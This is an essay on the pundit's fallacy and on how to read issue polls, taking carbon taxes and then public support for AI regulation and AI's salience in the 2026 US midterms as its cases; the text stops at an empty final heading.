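# The pundit's fallacy and its lessons for AI policy advocacy

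## What the pundit's fallacy is and how Yglesias reads polls

The pundit's fallacy is a commentator's belief that a politician would become more popular by adopting policies the commentator already wants. Matthew Yglesias, an American journalist who writes mostly about US politics and policy, named it. He has since paired it with a way of reading opinion polls, which starts from the suspicion that people who publish a poll on a policy often want that policy. Both the idea and the method apply to campaigners for and against AI regulation, since each side tells politicians that voters agree with it. But Yglesias developed the method in older disputes, above all the one over taxing carbon, and it is easiest to judge there because voters have had to decide.

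Yglesias defined the pundit's fallacy on 2 August 2010 in a post for ThinkProgress, a liberal news site. *The Pundit's Fallacy*, a post on The Non Sequitur, a blog about bad arguments, quotes the definition in full. Yglesias described the fallacy as thinking that a politician who wants better standing needs to "do what the pundit wants substantively". His example was Barack Obama, then in his second year as president. Progressive populists thought Obama's approval ratings would rise if he acted more like Ed Schultz, a combative left-wing broadcaster. Establishment centrists thought they would rise if he acted more like David Broder, a Washington Post columnist who liked bipartisanship. Yglesias then starts to explain that Obama really needs to follow Yglesias's own preferences, but corrects himself and says that politics doesn't work this way.

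The phrase is probably older than that post. In *Pundit's Fallacy*, a blog entry from George W. Bush's presidency, Joyner praises Yglesias's reply to a column by Thomas Friedman of the New York Times. As a reader quotes him below the entry, Friedman imagined Bush swapping his limousine for an armour-plated hybrid car and building an alliance of neoconservatives, evangelicals and greens. His prediction that Bush's popularity would then soar is an especially clear case of the fallacy.

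### In what sense it is a fallacy

"Fallacy" is a slightly odd word here, since the advice may be right. Perhaps Obama would have gained by acting like Ed Schultz. According to the blog The Non Sequitur, the pundit's mistake is to make a contested claim about millions of voters without the kind of evidence that could support it, which makes the fallacy a form of begging the question. The blog's example is the advice that Democrats should have courted white working-class voters by being less judgmental. That could well be true, but a story about a father-in-law who dislikes elites does not establish it.

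Chalmer, in *The Pundit's Fallacy and the Jews*, prefers to call the fallacy "the pundit's bias". He thinks the concept is useful for judging a body of work but useless against a single argument, because an author's liking for a conclusion doesn't refute the argument for it. A commentator who sometimes admits that a favoured policy would backfire can tell wishes from analysis, but one whose favourite policy always turns out to be the winning strategy is probably a hack. Chalmer's examples come from Jewish communal life, where people who welcome intermarriage tend to predict that it won't shrink the community and people who deplore it tend to predict that it will. He singles out the scholar Shaul Magid, who defended intermarriage while accepting that it would shrink the community.

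In *The people think what I think* (2024), the political scientists Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira tested whether people in politics project their own views onto the public. They surveyed unelected "political elites", including lobbyists, civil servants, judges, think-tank researchers, political journalists and opinion writers. According to Society Today's *Egocentrism in Politics*, 3,743 answered between November 2020 and January 2021. Each gave their own view of a set of policies on a five-point scale, then estimated what percentage of the public supported each one. In December 2020 Data for Progress, a progressive think tank that runs its own polls, asked 1,098 likely voters about the same policies. The elites' estimates differed from the voters' answers by 13.7 percentage points on average.

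Respondents misjudged public opinion in the direction of their own views. Furnas told the political scientist Matt Grossmann on the podcast episode *Elites misperceive the public* (2024) that, on the ten policies, strong supporters overestimated public support by about 12 points and strong opponents underestimated it by about 12. The pattern did not vary by party, strength of partisanship, trust in partisan news or occupation, and journalists and opinion writers showed it too.

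Only 5% of the people contacted replied, and the benchmark was itself an issue poll (a survey that asks whether people favour a policy, rather than whom they will vote for), which is the kind of poll Yglesias tells his readers to doubt. The second problem matters less than it appears. *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"* (Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reran the analysis with a different national survey as the benchmark and found that the results largely held. The gap between supporters and opponents of a policy also does not depend on the benchmark, because both groups were guessing the same number and their guesses differed by about 20 points.

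### How Yglesias reads a poll

Yglesias explained his method to Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. Wiblin and Harris (2022) published the conversation on 16 February 2022 as *Matthew Yglesias on avoiding the pundit's fallacy*.

Yglesias starts with who is paying for the poll. Some pollsters work for the media, some for issue advocates who want to hear that their position is popular, and some for campaigns trying to win an election. They all use the same survey techniques, but they have reason to ask different questions. An advocacy group can influence the answer through wording, question order or the choice of sample, and it can choose not to publish a result it dislikes. The advocacy polls that reach the public would therefore be a skewed selection even if every one of them were honest. Media pollsters are more believable because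 they have no stake in the result, but they don't lose their jobs over a question that was too gentle. A campaign that misreads the voters loses, so Yglesias gives the most weight to campaigns' own research, and campaigns keep most of it private.

Second, he looks for acquiescence bias, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever a question proposes. Researchers once attributed this to politeness on the telephone and expected it to disappear in internet surveys, but it didn't. A pollster who asks only "do you favour X?" can therefore find majorities for all kinds of proposals, including contradictory ones.

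Yglesias's remedy is the stress-tested question, which states the policy's cost and the opponents' argument before asking for a view. A question about a carbon tax would say roughly that some Democrats propose a price on carbon, which they say will cut emissions at the lowest cost, while Republicans say it will raise petrol and electricity prices by specific amounts. Those amounts must be real, not "a crazy lie". Yglesias reports that a carbon tax polls worse than the commercial legalisation of heroin when the question is asked this way.

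Wiblin objected that most people have never thought about carbon pricing, so any answer they give is noise, and suggested that on many subjects there may be no public opinion to find. Yglesias replied that people won't study the question before election day either. They will half-watch a few advertisements for and against, so their gut reaction to a short argument on each side predicts fairly well which side they will end up on.

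Finally, Yglesias advises anyone who suspects that a policy they cherish would also win votes to find a real political fight over it, in the past or in another country, and see what happened. He also argues that politicians want to win, so if a proposal were an easy way to do it, somebody would have tried it and others would have copied them. When no working politician will take up an idea, the most likely explanation is that it does badly in their surveys.

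### The carbon tax

The carbon tax is popular in polls. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, list the national surveys: 50% of Americans supported taxing carbon-based fuels in 2016, 68% supported making fossil-fuel companies pay a carbon tax in 2018, and 72% did in 2019. The later figures may be higher because the question said companies would pay.

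Support for climate action falls when respondents hear that they would pay for it themselves. Yglesias's favorite survey on this is a June 2019 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in Reuters' *Americans demand climate action (as long as it doesn't cost much)* (2019). Nearly 70% of respondents wanted the United States to take "aggressive" action on climate change, but only a third would support an extra $100 a year in tax to help. A separate AP-NORC poll of 1,202 adults (2020) found a similar pattern. To combat climate change, 57% would accept a monthly fee of $1 on their electricity bill, and 28% would accept $10, which comes to $120 a year. However, support for a carbon tax in the same poll generally rose when respondents heard how the government would use the money, so a fair stress test has to mention a policy's benefits as well as its cost.

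Voters in Washington State, which leans heavily Democratic, have rejected a carbon tax twice. Both proposals started at $15 per ton of carbon dioxide. Initiative 732, in 2016, would have returned the revenue, mainly through a lower sales tax and a credit for low earners. It got 40.75% of the vote. Initiative 1631, in 2018, would have spent the revenue mostly on clean energy and other environmental projects, and its drafters deliberately called the charge a "fee". It got 43.44%. High Country News' *What killed Washington's carbon tax?* recalls that polls shortly before the 2018 vote had pointed to a close result.

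Supporters can find a different excuse for each defeat. In 2018 opponents, chiefly oil companies, outspent them by $31.6 million to $16.4 million. In 2016 supporters outspent opponents by $3.2 million to $1.4 million, but most of the state's main alliance of green and labour groups opposed the measure or declined to back it, partly because its members wanted the revenue for their own priorities.

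Anderson and colleagues tried to estimate how much the campaigns themselves had reduced support. On the day of the 2018 election and the day before, they surveyed 4,125 Americans online and showed them the ballot text of Initiative 1631. Washington residents said how they would vote, and everyone else said how they would vote if their own state held such a ballot. Washingtonians were 20 percentage points less favourable than people elsewhere with the same ideology and demographics, with a standard error of five points. They showed no such gap on eleven other energy and environmental questions, so a general lack of concern for the environment does not explain the difference. Anderson and colleagues conclude that living through two real campaigns had lowered support. They cannot separate the possible effects of opponents telling voters that the "fee" was a tax, advertising spending, and greater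 caution when the vote is real. From the Washington results they also forecast that neither version would pass in any other state that lets citizens put laws on the ballot, with support highest in Massachusetts, at 49.1%.

So far this is a strong case for Yglesias, who told Wiblin that the tax had "lost badly, twice". His evidence from Europe is weaker. He said that European politicians behave as if stiff carbon pricing would be very unpopular. When Wiblin suggested that the price in the EU's carbon market was no longer so low, Yglesias replied only that it was still low.

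Washington voted on carbon pricing a third time in November 2024, when opponents put Initiative 2117 on the ballot to repeal the carbon market that the legislature had created in 2021. The market makes large emitters buy permits, and Republican legislators had attacked it as a "hidden gas tax", as DLA Piper (2024) notes. Nearly 62% of voters rejected the repeal. Yglesias had allowed for something like this in the interview, where he observed that policies tend to last once they are in place, citing the backlash both when Congress passed Obama's health care law and when there was a later attempt to remove it. The first two votes therefore show only that Washingtonians would not vote to introduce a carbon price, not that they would be unwilling to live under one.

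### What happens to popular measures by polling day

One policy in one state is weak evidence for a general rule. Yglesias told Wiblin that academics who compare early polls with referendum results find that very popular measures do worse than expected and very unpopular ones do better, "but only modestly so".

The closest research to this is by Jonathan Robinson, a data scientist at the Democratic-aligned firm Catalist, and the political scientists Christopher Warshaw and John Sides. They took state ballot measures going back to 1958 and matched about 200 of them with estimates of each state's opinion on the issue, based on national surveys. Robinson described the results in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* (Grossmann 2022). Polls and votes had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7, so the polls were informative. But they overstated support for popular proposals and understated it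 for unpopular ones, as Morris (2021) explains in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling — but there's a catch*. The polls did not favour either party's causes. Gun background checks and minimum-wage rises, which the left supports, got less support at the ballot box than in polls, and so did laws requiring parental consent for a minor's abortion, which the right supports.

Yglesias was right about the direction, but "modestly" can understate the gap between polls and votes. In Nevada in 2016, Robinson and his colleagues put support for universal background checks at 86%, but the measure to introduce them passed with 50.4%.

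Part of the difference comes from what the poll asked about. The Nevada estimate rests on a general question about background checks. Polls about a particular measure during its campaign show a gentler decline in support. In California, a CalMatters analysis carried by Fox and Hounds Daily found that net support (the share in favour minus the share against) fell by about 7 points a month on average. Of the measures studied, 71% lost ground and 29% gained it, and proposals to raise taxes lost support faster than most. Seven points of net support is only three or four points of the vote, but at that pace a measure leading 60 to 40 three months before election day would end up slightly behind.

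Robinson and his colleagues suspected that support falls because of status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. In 2022 they asked roughly 6,000 people about Medicaid expansion, parental consent for abortion, background checks and legal marijuana. Some respondents got a standard survey question, some a version that stressed the change from current law, and others the language of a ballot paper. *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* (2023) reports that status quo bias probably accounts for some of the gap but not all of it, and that the effect did not always run in the predicted direction. Morris adds that polls sample all adults, while the people who turn out to vote are somewhat less liberal. That would explain why liberal measures underperform, but not why popular conservative ones do too.

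*Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2021) offers a third account, the one that best suits Yglesias. It argues that arguments against a measure work better than arguments for it because people give more weight to negative claims, and that uninformed voters do not start out at "no". If so, a survey question that omits the opponents' case omits the more persuasive side of the campaign.

Some writers dispute that ballot results measure opinion better than polls do. When Nate Cohn of the New York Times used the background-check votes to cast doubt on issue polls, a contributor to The Hill replied that the measures had won in three of the four states. An article in The Fulcrum lists other issues on which polls and votes agreed, including abortion rights, term limits and the minimum wage. In Maine, 86% voted to ban foreign spending on elections, against 79% support in a national survey, so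 support for a very popular measure doesn't always shrink at the ballot. Much of the disagreement arises because one side looks at which position wins and the other looks at the margin. A poll can predict the winner and still badly overstate support, as happened by 36 points in Nevada. Knowing the likely winner may be enough for a politician deciding whether a policy is safe to support, but the margin matters a great deal to one deciding whether to build a campaign on it. Issue polls seem decent at ranking policies by popularity and poor at predicting how big a majority will be left after a contested campaign.

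### Objections to the method

The obvious objection is that nobody else can see the evidence Yglesias trusts most, which is what campaign staff tell him in confidence. He admitted to Wiblin that if people want to believe he or his sources are lying, it is hard for him to prove otherwise. But he can compare what the staff tell him with public evidence: the Reuters poll, the Washington votes, and the fact that practical politicians seldom campaign on green taxes. This is a reasonable answer, but it concedes more than he seems to notice, because readers who can check only the public evidence should rely only on that, and so should set aside the heroin comparison.

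The last item on his public list, what politicians avoid talking about, is the least reliable. It counts as evidence only if politicians know what voters think. Yglesias believes that ordinary working politicians know more about this than his readers do. Yet Brack, Breunig and colleagues (2023) describe research in which elected politicians also assume that voters share their preferences. Earlier US studies found that elected officials believe their constituents to be more conservative than they are. Furnas suggested to Grossmann that this is because the people who call the office and attend town halls tend to be older, whiter and better off. A politician's silence may therefore reflect either a good private poll or the views of the people who contacted the office recently.

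Wiblin also worried that, with so many polls available, readers can pick the ones that match what they already believe. He included himself. He had grown up in Australia during its carbon tax fight and seen the attack advertisements work, so he disbelieved any survey in which the tax was popular. Yglesias agreed that prior beliefs affect how people read polls. He suggested relying more on real political battles and distrusting one's own sense of what is persuasive, unless one has a record of switching between parties. He reckons that about 90% of Americans are firmly on one side and are bad at imagining the few who are not. His advice helps, but people can be as selective about political battles as they are about polls. Those who want carbon pricing to be unpopular will cite Washington in 2016 and 2018, while those who want it to be popular will cite Washington in 2024.

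In *When In Doubt, Pretend Everything Fits Your Preexisting Conclusions* (2024), published by the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, Henry Burke accuses Yglesias of committing the fallacy himself. Yglesias had posted a chart of popular positions as evidence that moderation wins votes. Burke found that the chart included Social Security, Medicare, the minimum wage and the cost of living, which he considers progressive causes. Moderates had tried to cut Social Security a decade or so earlier. Yglesias had argued against raising the minimum wage and had scoffed at complaints about corporate price gouging, which poll very well.

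Yglesias does better on Chalmer's test than Burke allows. He thinks a carbon tax is good policy but expects it to lose, and he was glad that Australia's government tried one because it was "the right thing to do". He wants public money for research on supervolcanoes but thinks it would be crazy for a president to campaign on it. The minimum wage also counts in his favour, since he lists it as popular despite having argued against it, so he is hardly projecting his own views onto voters. Burke finds that the popular policies are progressive ones, which is what a progressive would hope to find. But Burke does identify a real weakness in the broader advice that moderation wins. If "moderate" can include defending Social Security and raising the minimum wage, it is hard to see what poll or election could count against that advice.

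## Whether public support for AI regulation is firm

Safety advocates can point to several years of polls, from many pollsters, that show large majorities in both parties for AI regulation. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants strict rules, cites "dozens of polls". Advocates can also cite pollsters who are not their allies. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News survey in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

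Doubters answer that these poll questions rarely mention a downside or an opponent, and that few respondents have thought much about the subject. Gallup found in 2025 that Americans would rather keep rules for safety and security even if development slows, but it did not ask which rules. Supporters may have different concerns in mind, such as children's chatbots, lost jobs or machines that escape human control. The majority may split when a legislator has to write a single bill.

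### The polls of autumn 2026

The two polls with the best samples came from universities. AP-NORC, a joint venture of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The University of Southern California asked 2,980 Americans in October whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% said it was doing too little, including 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans.

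Two more polls came from commercial pollsters. In one that Ipsos ran for the news agency Reuters, most voters thought that Congress and the Trump administration were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, which two Harris firms run for a political studies centre at Harvard, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

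The fifth poll is from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that also advises on political messages. In its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Among Democrats, 74% wanted more, compared with 56% of independents and 61% of Republicans.

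If advocacy groups' polls were creating the appearance of a majority, they should show more support than other polls, but they don't. Navigator's figure is ten points below USC's. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a safety advocate whose run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. Only half of voters in that poll said AI was moving too fast, well below AP-NORC's 64%. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is enough to reject the doubters' simplest claim, that the majority is a product of advocacy groups' polling.

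The gap between the parties varies more from poll to poll than overall support does. Democrats are more supportive of regulation than Republicans in the USC and Navigator polls. But a Vanderbilt University poll in March found 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats in favour of regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). The wording probably explains part of the difference, since Democrats are more likely to be judging the Trump administration when asked whether the government does "too little" than when asked about regulation in general.

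### Support for particular measures

People who support "more regulation" of AI want more than they think exists now, but they haven't endorsed any particular law. Results can change a lot when the question becomes specific, as polls on a federal AI agency show. When Harris asked voters about the idea, 74% were in favor. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 33% picked a new federal agency and 48% picked independent experts outside government and industry. These results are consistent, since people can accept an agency without trusting it most, but a legislator who reads only the Harris result will overestimate how much voters like the idea.

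*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for government oversight of AI. In the survey, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. Federal testing for national security risks had less support, with 59% in favor and 23% opposed. The highest figures were 86% for a guaranteed "off switch", 84% for action by Congress on the risk of losing control, and 82% for not building AI smarter than humans until companies can control it. All three came from agree-or-disagree statements that offered no alternative, the format most exposed to acquiescence bias. When respondents had to choose between oversight and a lighter approach, support for oversight ranged from 62% to 78%.

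Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative offered. The institute asked voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Supporters and opponents of a pause could therefore both quote the survey accurately. Support for a ban on local data centers likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centers with no AI rules to data centers with safeguards. Dean Ball, a policy writer sceptical of AI regulation, drew a similar lesson from another survey in Politico's *Poll* (2026), saying that Americans "don't actually want to shut the whole thing down".

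Liability also polls well. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, surveyed almost 6,200 people, mostly in Republican-leaning states, and found majority support for penalising AI companies that cause harm (Institute for Family Studies, 2026).

### Three polls on one California bill

The clearest example of how wording can change poll results comes from 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very expensive AI models to write and follow plans for preventing mass casualties or damage. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

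The AI Policy Institute supported the aims of SB 1047 and polled on the bill repeatedly. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill and hired the firm Bold Decision to poll on it. Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm, wrote up the results. After critics attacked the institute's wording, its director, Daniel Colson, drafted a new poll with Ball, who was then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. The three questions appear in the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), Rosenblatt (2024), *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, and the institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

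| | AI Policy Institute, July | Rosenblatt for the Chamber, August | AI Policy Institute with Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Requires safety tests; makes developers liable for catastrophic harm if they neglected precautions | Creates a state agency to decide how companies develop AI; could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars | Requires safety protocols, audits and certification; creates a state board; lets the attorney general sue |
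| Case for | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Case against | Red tape, fear mongering, lost innovation, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies, investment and jobs leaving California | Harm to open-source AI and more concentrated power in the industry |
| Sample | 1,000 Californians | 1,005 likely voters | 1,018 likely voters |
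| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

The Chamber's question differs from the others in leaving out the supporters' case. It also came just after respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The question's warning about small startups was misleading too. The American Prospect reported that the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, more than the estimated cost of any known model at the time. The Chamber replied that its wording came from the bill's text. The question doesn't meet Yglesias's standard for a stress test, which has to use real costs, but it gives some idea of how voters might react if they heard only the opponents' advertisements.

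Even after all that, opposition fell short of a majority. When a critic helped write the question, support was three points above the institute's July figure, though below the 70% it had found in late August. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, had reported 77% in May. So the co-sponsor's number was inflated, but most of the support remained when the question was fairer.

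Support was softer than 62% suggests, however. Later in the joint poll, respondents read a longer set of objections, including that the state should deal with current harms and leave long-term risks to the federal government. After reading them, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the poll added the names of prominent people and groups on each side, the split was 48% to 33%, and the supporters' lead had shrunk from 37 points to 15. Part of the drop may come from asking which side people agreed with rather than asking about the bill itself. Support was also soft in the July poll, where 59% supported the bill but only 47% thought their legislators should vote for it, and 38% weren't sure.

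### The same trick from both sides

Industry groups have also found majorities for what they want. In November 2025 Congress was considering whether to override state AI laws. TechNet, a technology trade group, hired the pollster Morning Consult to ask 1,978 registered voters whether they preferred "a single national development policy" on AI or "50 individual states mandating their own". In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71% chose the national policy. After about a dozen more questions, nearly all stressing the dangers of differing state laws or of losing to China, 75% chose it.

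That same month the Institute for Family Studies polled voters on whether Congress should use a military spending bill to stop states from regulating AI, and 57% opposed the idea while 19% supported it.

Both sides could tell Congress that voters agreed with them. But TechNet asked about a national policy that would replace the state laws, while the institute did not mention a replacement. The AI Policy Institute distinguished between these possibilities in its June 2026 survey, where 50% would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, 20% would let states set their own rules even after that, and 16% would bar them from regulating. Most voters seem to like a national standard but dislike having no rules until one passes.

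A poll's sponsor can get a favorable result by choosing among fair questions, even without a loaded one. Suppose a group that wants the government to license frontier AI (the most capable models) tries five wordings, each on 1,000 people.

| Invented question | Support |
|---|---|
| Should the government make sure AI is safe before companies release it? | 78% |
| Should companies need a licence to release the most powerful AI? | 69% |
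| The same, with one argument from each side | 60% |
| The same, adding that licences may slow medical research and help China | 52% |
| The same, adding the cost to taxpayers of a new agency | 46% |

The group announces that 78% of Americans want AI licensing and leaves out the results from the other four wordings. An industry association runs the same questions, picks the wording that got 46% support, and announces that most Americans don't support licensing. Both figures are real, but they are 32 points apart. The margin of error, about three points here, doesn't reflect this difference because it covers only sampling error. If true support were 61% for all five wordings, chance would typically put the highest result less than two points above the average. The rest of the 17-point difference between 61% and 78% comes from the choice of wording.

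The remedy is to publish everything, as the AI Policy Institute did in June 2026, including eight framings of federal oversight for which support ranged from 59% to 78%. Readers can then catch its mistakes. According to one chart's heading, "every oversight measure tested clears 65%" among Republicans, but the chart omits two measures reported elsewhere, government-led safety standards (61% Republican support) and coordinating standards with allies (49%).

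Selection can also happen before the interviews start, when pollsters choose the questions. In 2026, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed competitive states and districts and found bipartisan agreement on dozens of policies, some of them about AI. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the program chose questions that had already won bipartisan support in earlier surveys. The results are therefore good evidence about those policies but little evidence of how often the parties agree overall.

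### Costs, China and counterarguments

In the Reuters poll on climate change, support fell by more than half once people heard what they would pay. The closest AI equivalent is an earlier survey by the Maryland programme, which took 1,202 adults through a briefing and a debate in summer 2025. Experts from both sides reviewed the material. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or medical cover, to pass a government-approved test before use. Opponents said that testing would slow innovation, raise consumer prices and give bureaucrats too much power, and that companies already had good reasons not to harm their customers. Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the arguments in full.

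The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 59% and 69% of respondents found each opposing argument convincing, while between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing. At the end, 79% favoured the tests, compared with 81% in 2024. Among Republicans, 84% favoured them.

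This is the best evidence that support is firm, but it has gaps. Respondents did not give their view before the debate, so the survey cannot show how far the arguments moved them. In the first pair of arguments, 83% found the case for testing convincing and 60% the case against, so at least 43% found both convincing. Some of them surely saw merit in both, but others may just have been inclined to agree. The question also left out what the proposal would cost and which party backed it, both of which would come up in a real campaign.

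Competition with China is the cost that opponents of regulation raise most often, and here the wording matters a great deal:

- In December 2025 Fox News offered voters a careful approach to AI or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten chose care. Being careful is not the same as being regulated, however.
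- Change Research, a polling firm, asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 about stricter rules that might cost the United States its lead. A majority still wanted the rules, and more Republicans were for them than against, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.
- A March 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026) asked which was the bigger risk: limited regulation, or "strict government regulations" that might let China take the lead. Limited regulation won by only 43% to 33%.
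- An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling group, asked the same question before and after raising the Chinese threat. The share who wanted AI developed as fast as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits.

The China argument therefore persuades some people, and it can reduce an overwhelming lead for regulation to an ordinary one. It did not put opponents of regulation ahead in any of these polls. Free speech may be a stronger argument against some rules. A Morning Consult survey for FIRE, a free-speech group, found strong support for putting free speech first when legislators write AI rules, though 60% of voters still thought AI-generated content was a greater threat to elections than regulating it.

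Experiments suggest a more modest preference for safety than polls do. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals, which varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected the choice. Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, about four times the effect of either of the other features. Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly. But a 12-point effect is much smaller than the 70-point margin (78% to 8%) that the AI Policy Institute found for safety standards over no regulation. When people choose between two plausible regulatory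 schemes, they give safety more weight than innovation but still value innovation.

None of these surveys included an estimate of what regulation would cost respondents in dollars, which is the kind of question that most reduced support for climate policy. Support for AI rules may be less sensitive to cost, because a few large companies would pay first, rather than every driver. Still, the Nevada vote on background checks is a reason for caution. A proposal that starts at 62% to 25%, as SB 1047 did in its fairest poll, can lose less support than background checks could before it no longer has a majority.

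### How much people know

Doubters are right that many respondents know little about AI. In the Maryland survey, 31% had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, told Wiblin in 2025 that only 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT. When Pew asked people to describe AI's risks in their own words, a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

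Lundgren and Tallberg found that more knowledgeable people were more in favour of regulation, which suggests that support doesn't rest on ignorance. Political ideology made no difference. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, similarly found that people who scored well on knowledge wanted heavier regulation, while people who scored badly were more lukewarm. People who called themselves experts or used AI often were more like the low scorers, and were more open to letting companies take part. These findings don't prove that learning about AI makes people want to regulate it, since worried people may read more about it. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion to keep changing as people experience AI's effects, and they compare it to nuclear energy, where support for regulation has responded sharply to dramatic events.

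## Whether AI moves votes: the evidence of the 2026 midterm elections

Most Americans want AI regulated, but a politician also needs to know whether the issue will affect how anyone votes. Pollsters use the term "salience" for how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. Salience is separate from which side people take, since nearly everyone can favor a policy without anyone basing their vote on it.

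Before the midterms of 3 November 2026, each side in the argument over AI regulation held the view that suited it about how much AI mattered to voters. Four days before the vote, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that safety groups were publishing analyses and advertisements almost daily and insisting that AI would sway races. Industry groups replied that people don't hate AI enough to change their votes, and that the safety groups were trying to take credit for wins they had not caused.

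In February, Yglesias wrote in *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real* (2026) that he kept hearing about a massive backlash to come, even from AI executives, several of whom expected anti-AI populism to be a major issue in 2028. He was "pretty skeptical". He thought people who object to data centers were worried about local impacts rather than about AI.

### How many voters cared

The share of voters who cared about AI ranged from under 0.5% to 56%, depending on the question. Hashim and colleagues give the results of the New York Times/Siena and Reuters/Ipsos polls. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a finding by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Reason, a libertarian magazine, cites an October NBC News poll. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a June survey of 3,008 voters by The Argument, a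 political magazine. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares the Election Day surveys with a poll that OpenAI commissioned from the firm TrueDot.

| Survey | What people had to say | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NYT/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding their vote, with a free choice of answer | Under 0.5% (AI or data centers) |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% (AI) |
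| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the US today | 3% (AI) |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% (AI data centers) |
| TrueDot, October | The most important issue in their vote, out of 15 | 3% (data centers) |
| The Argument, June | Their top two issues | 6% (AI) |
| AP Voter Poll, Election Day | Whether AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
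| NBC exit poll, Election Day | How big a factor AI and data centers were in their vote for Congress | 56% (23% crucial, 33% major) |

These results hardly contradict each other. In the questions with tiny results, respondents had to pick one issue, so AI was counted only if they ranked it above the cost of living and everything else. Someone who ranked it second was counted the same as someone who didn't care about it. In the exit poll, respondents rated each issue separately and could call every one a major factor. Many nearly did, with 90% saying it of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement. The figures for those four issues and AI, which came last, add up to 382%, so the average voter named almost four of the five.

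The 56% is probably also too high. TrueDot randomly split its sample of 1,952 registered voters and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote; 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. The figure fell to 33%. The first version presupposes some influence, much as an agree-or-disagree question invites agreement. OpenAI, the poll's sponsor, would presumably have liked a low number, but sponsorship can't easily explain the 24-point gap between two randomly assigned halves of the same sample.

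None of these questions shows whether anyone voted differently. A loyal Democrat can truthfully call data centers crucial even if they would have voted Democratic anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still mostly voted Republican.

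Fear of AI is even further removed from voting on it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both thought it likely and ranked AI that highly. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two must therefore have had reasons other than thinking extinction was likely.

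### The local votes on data centers

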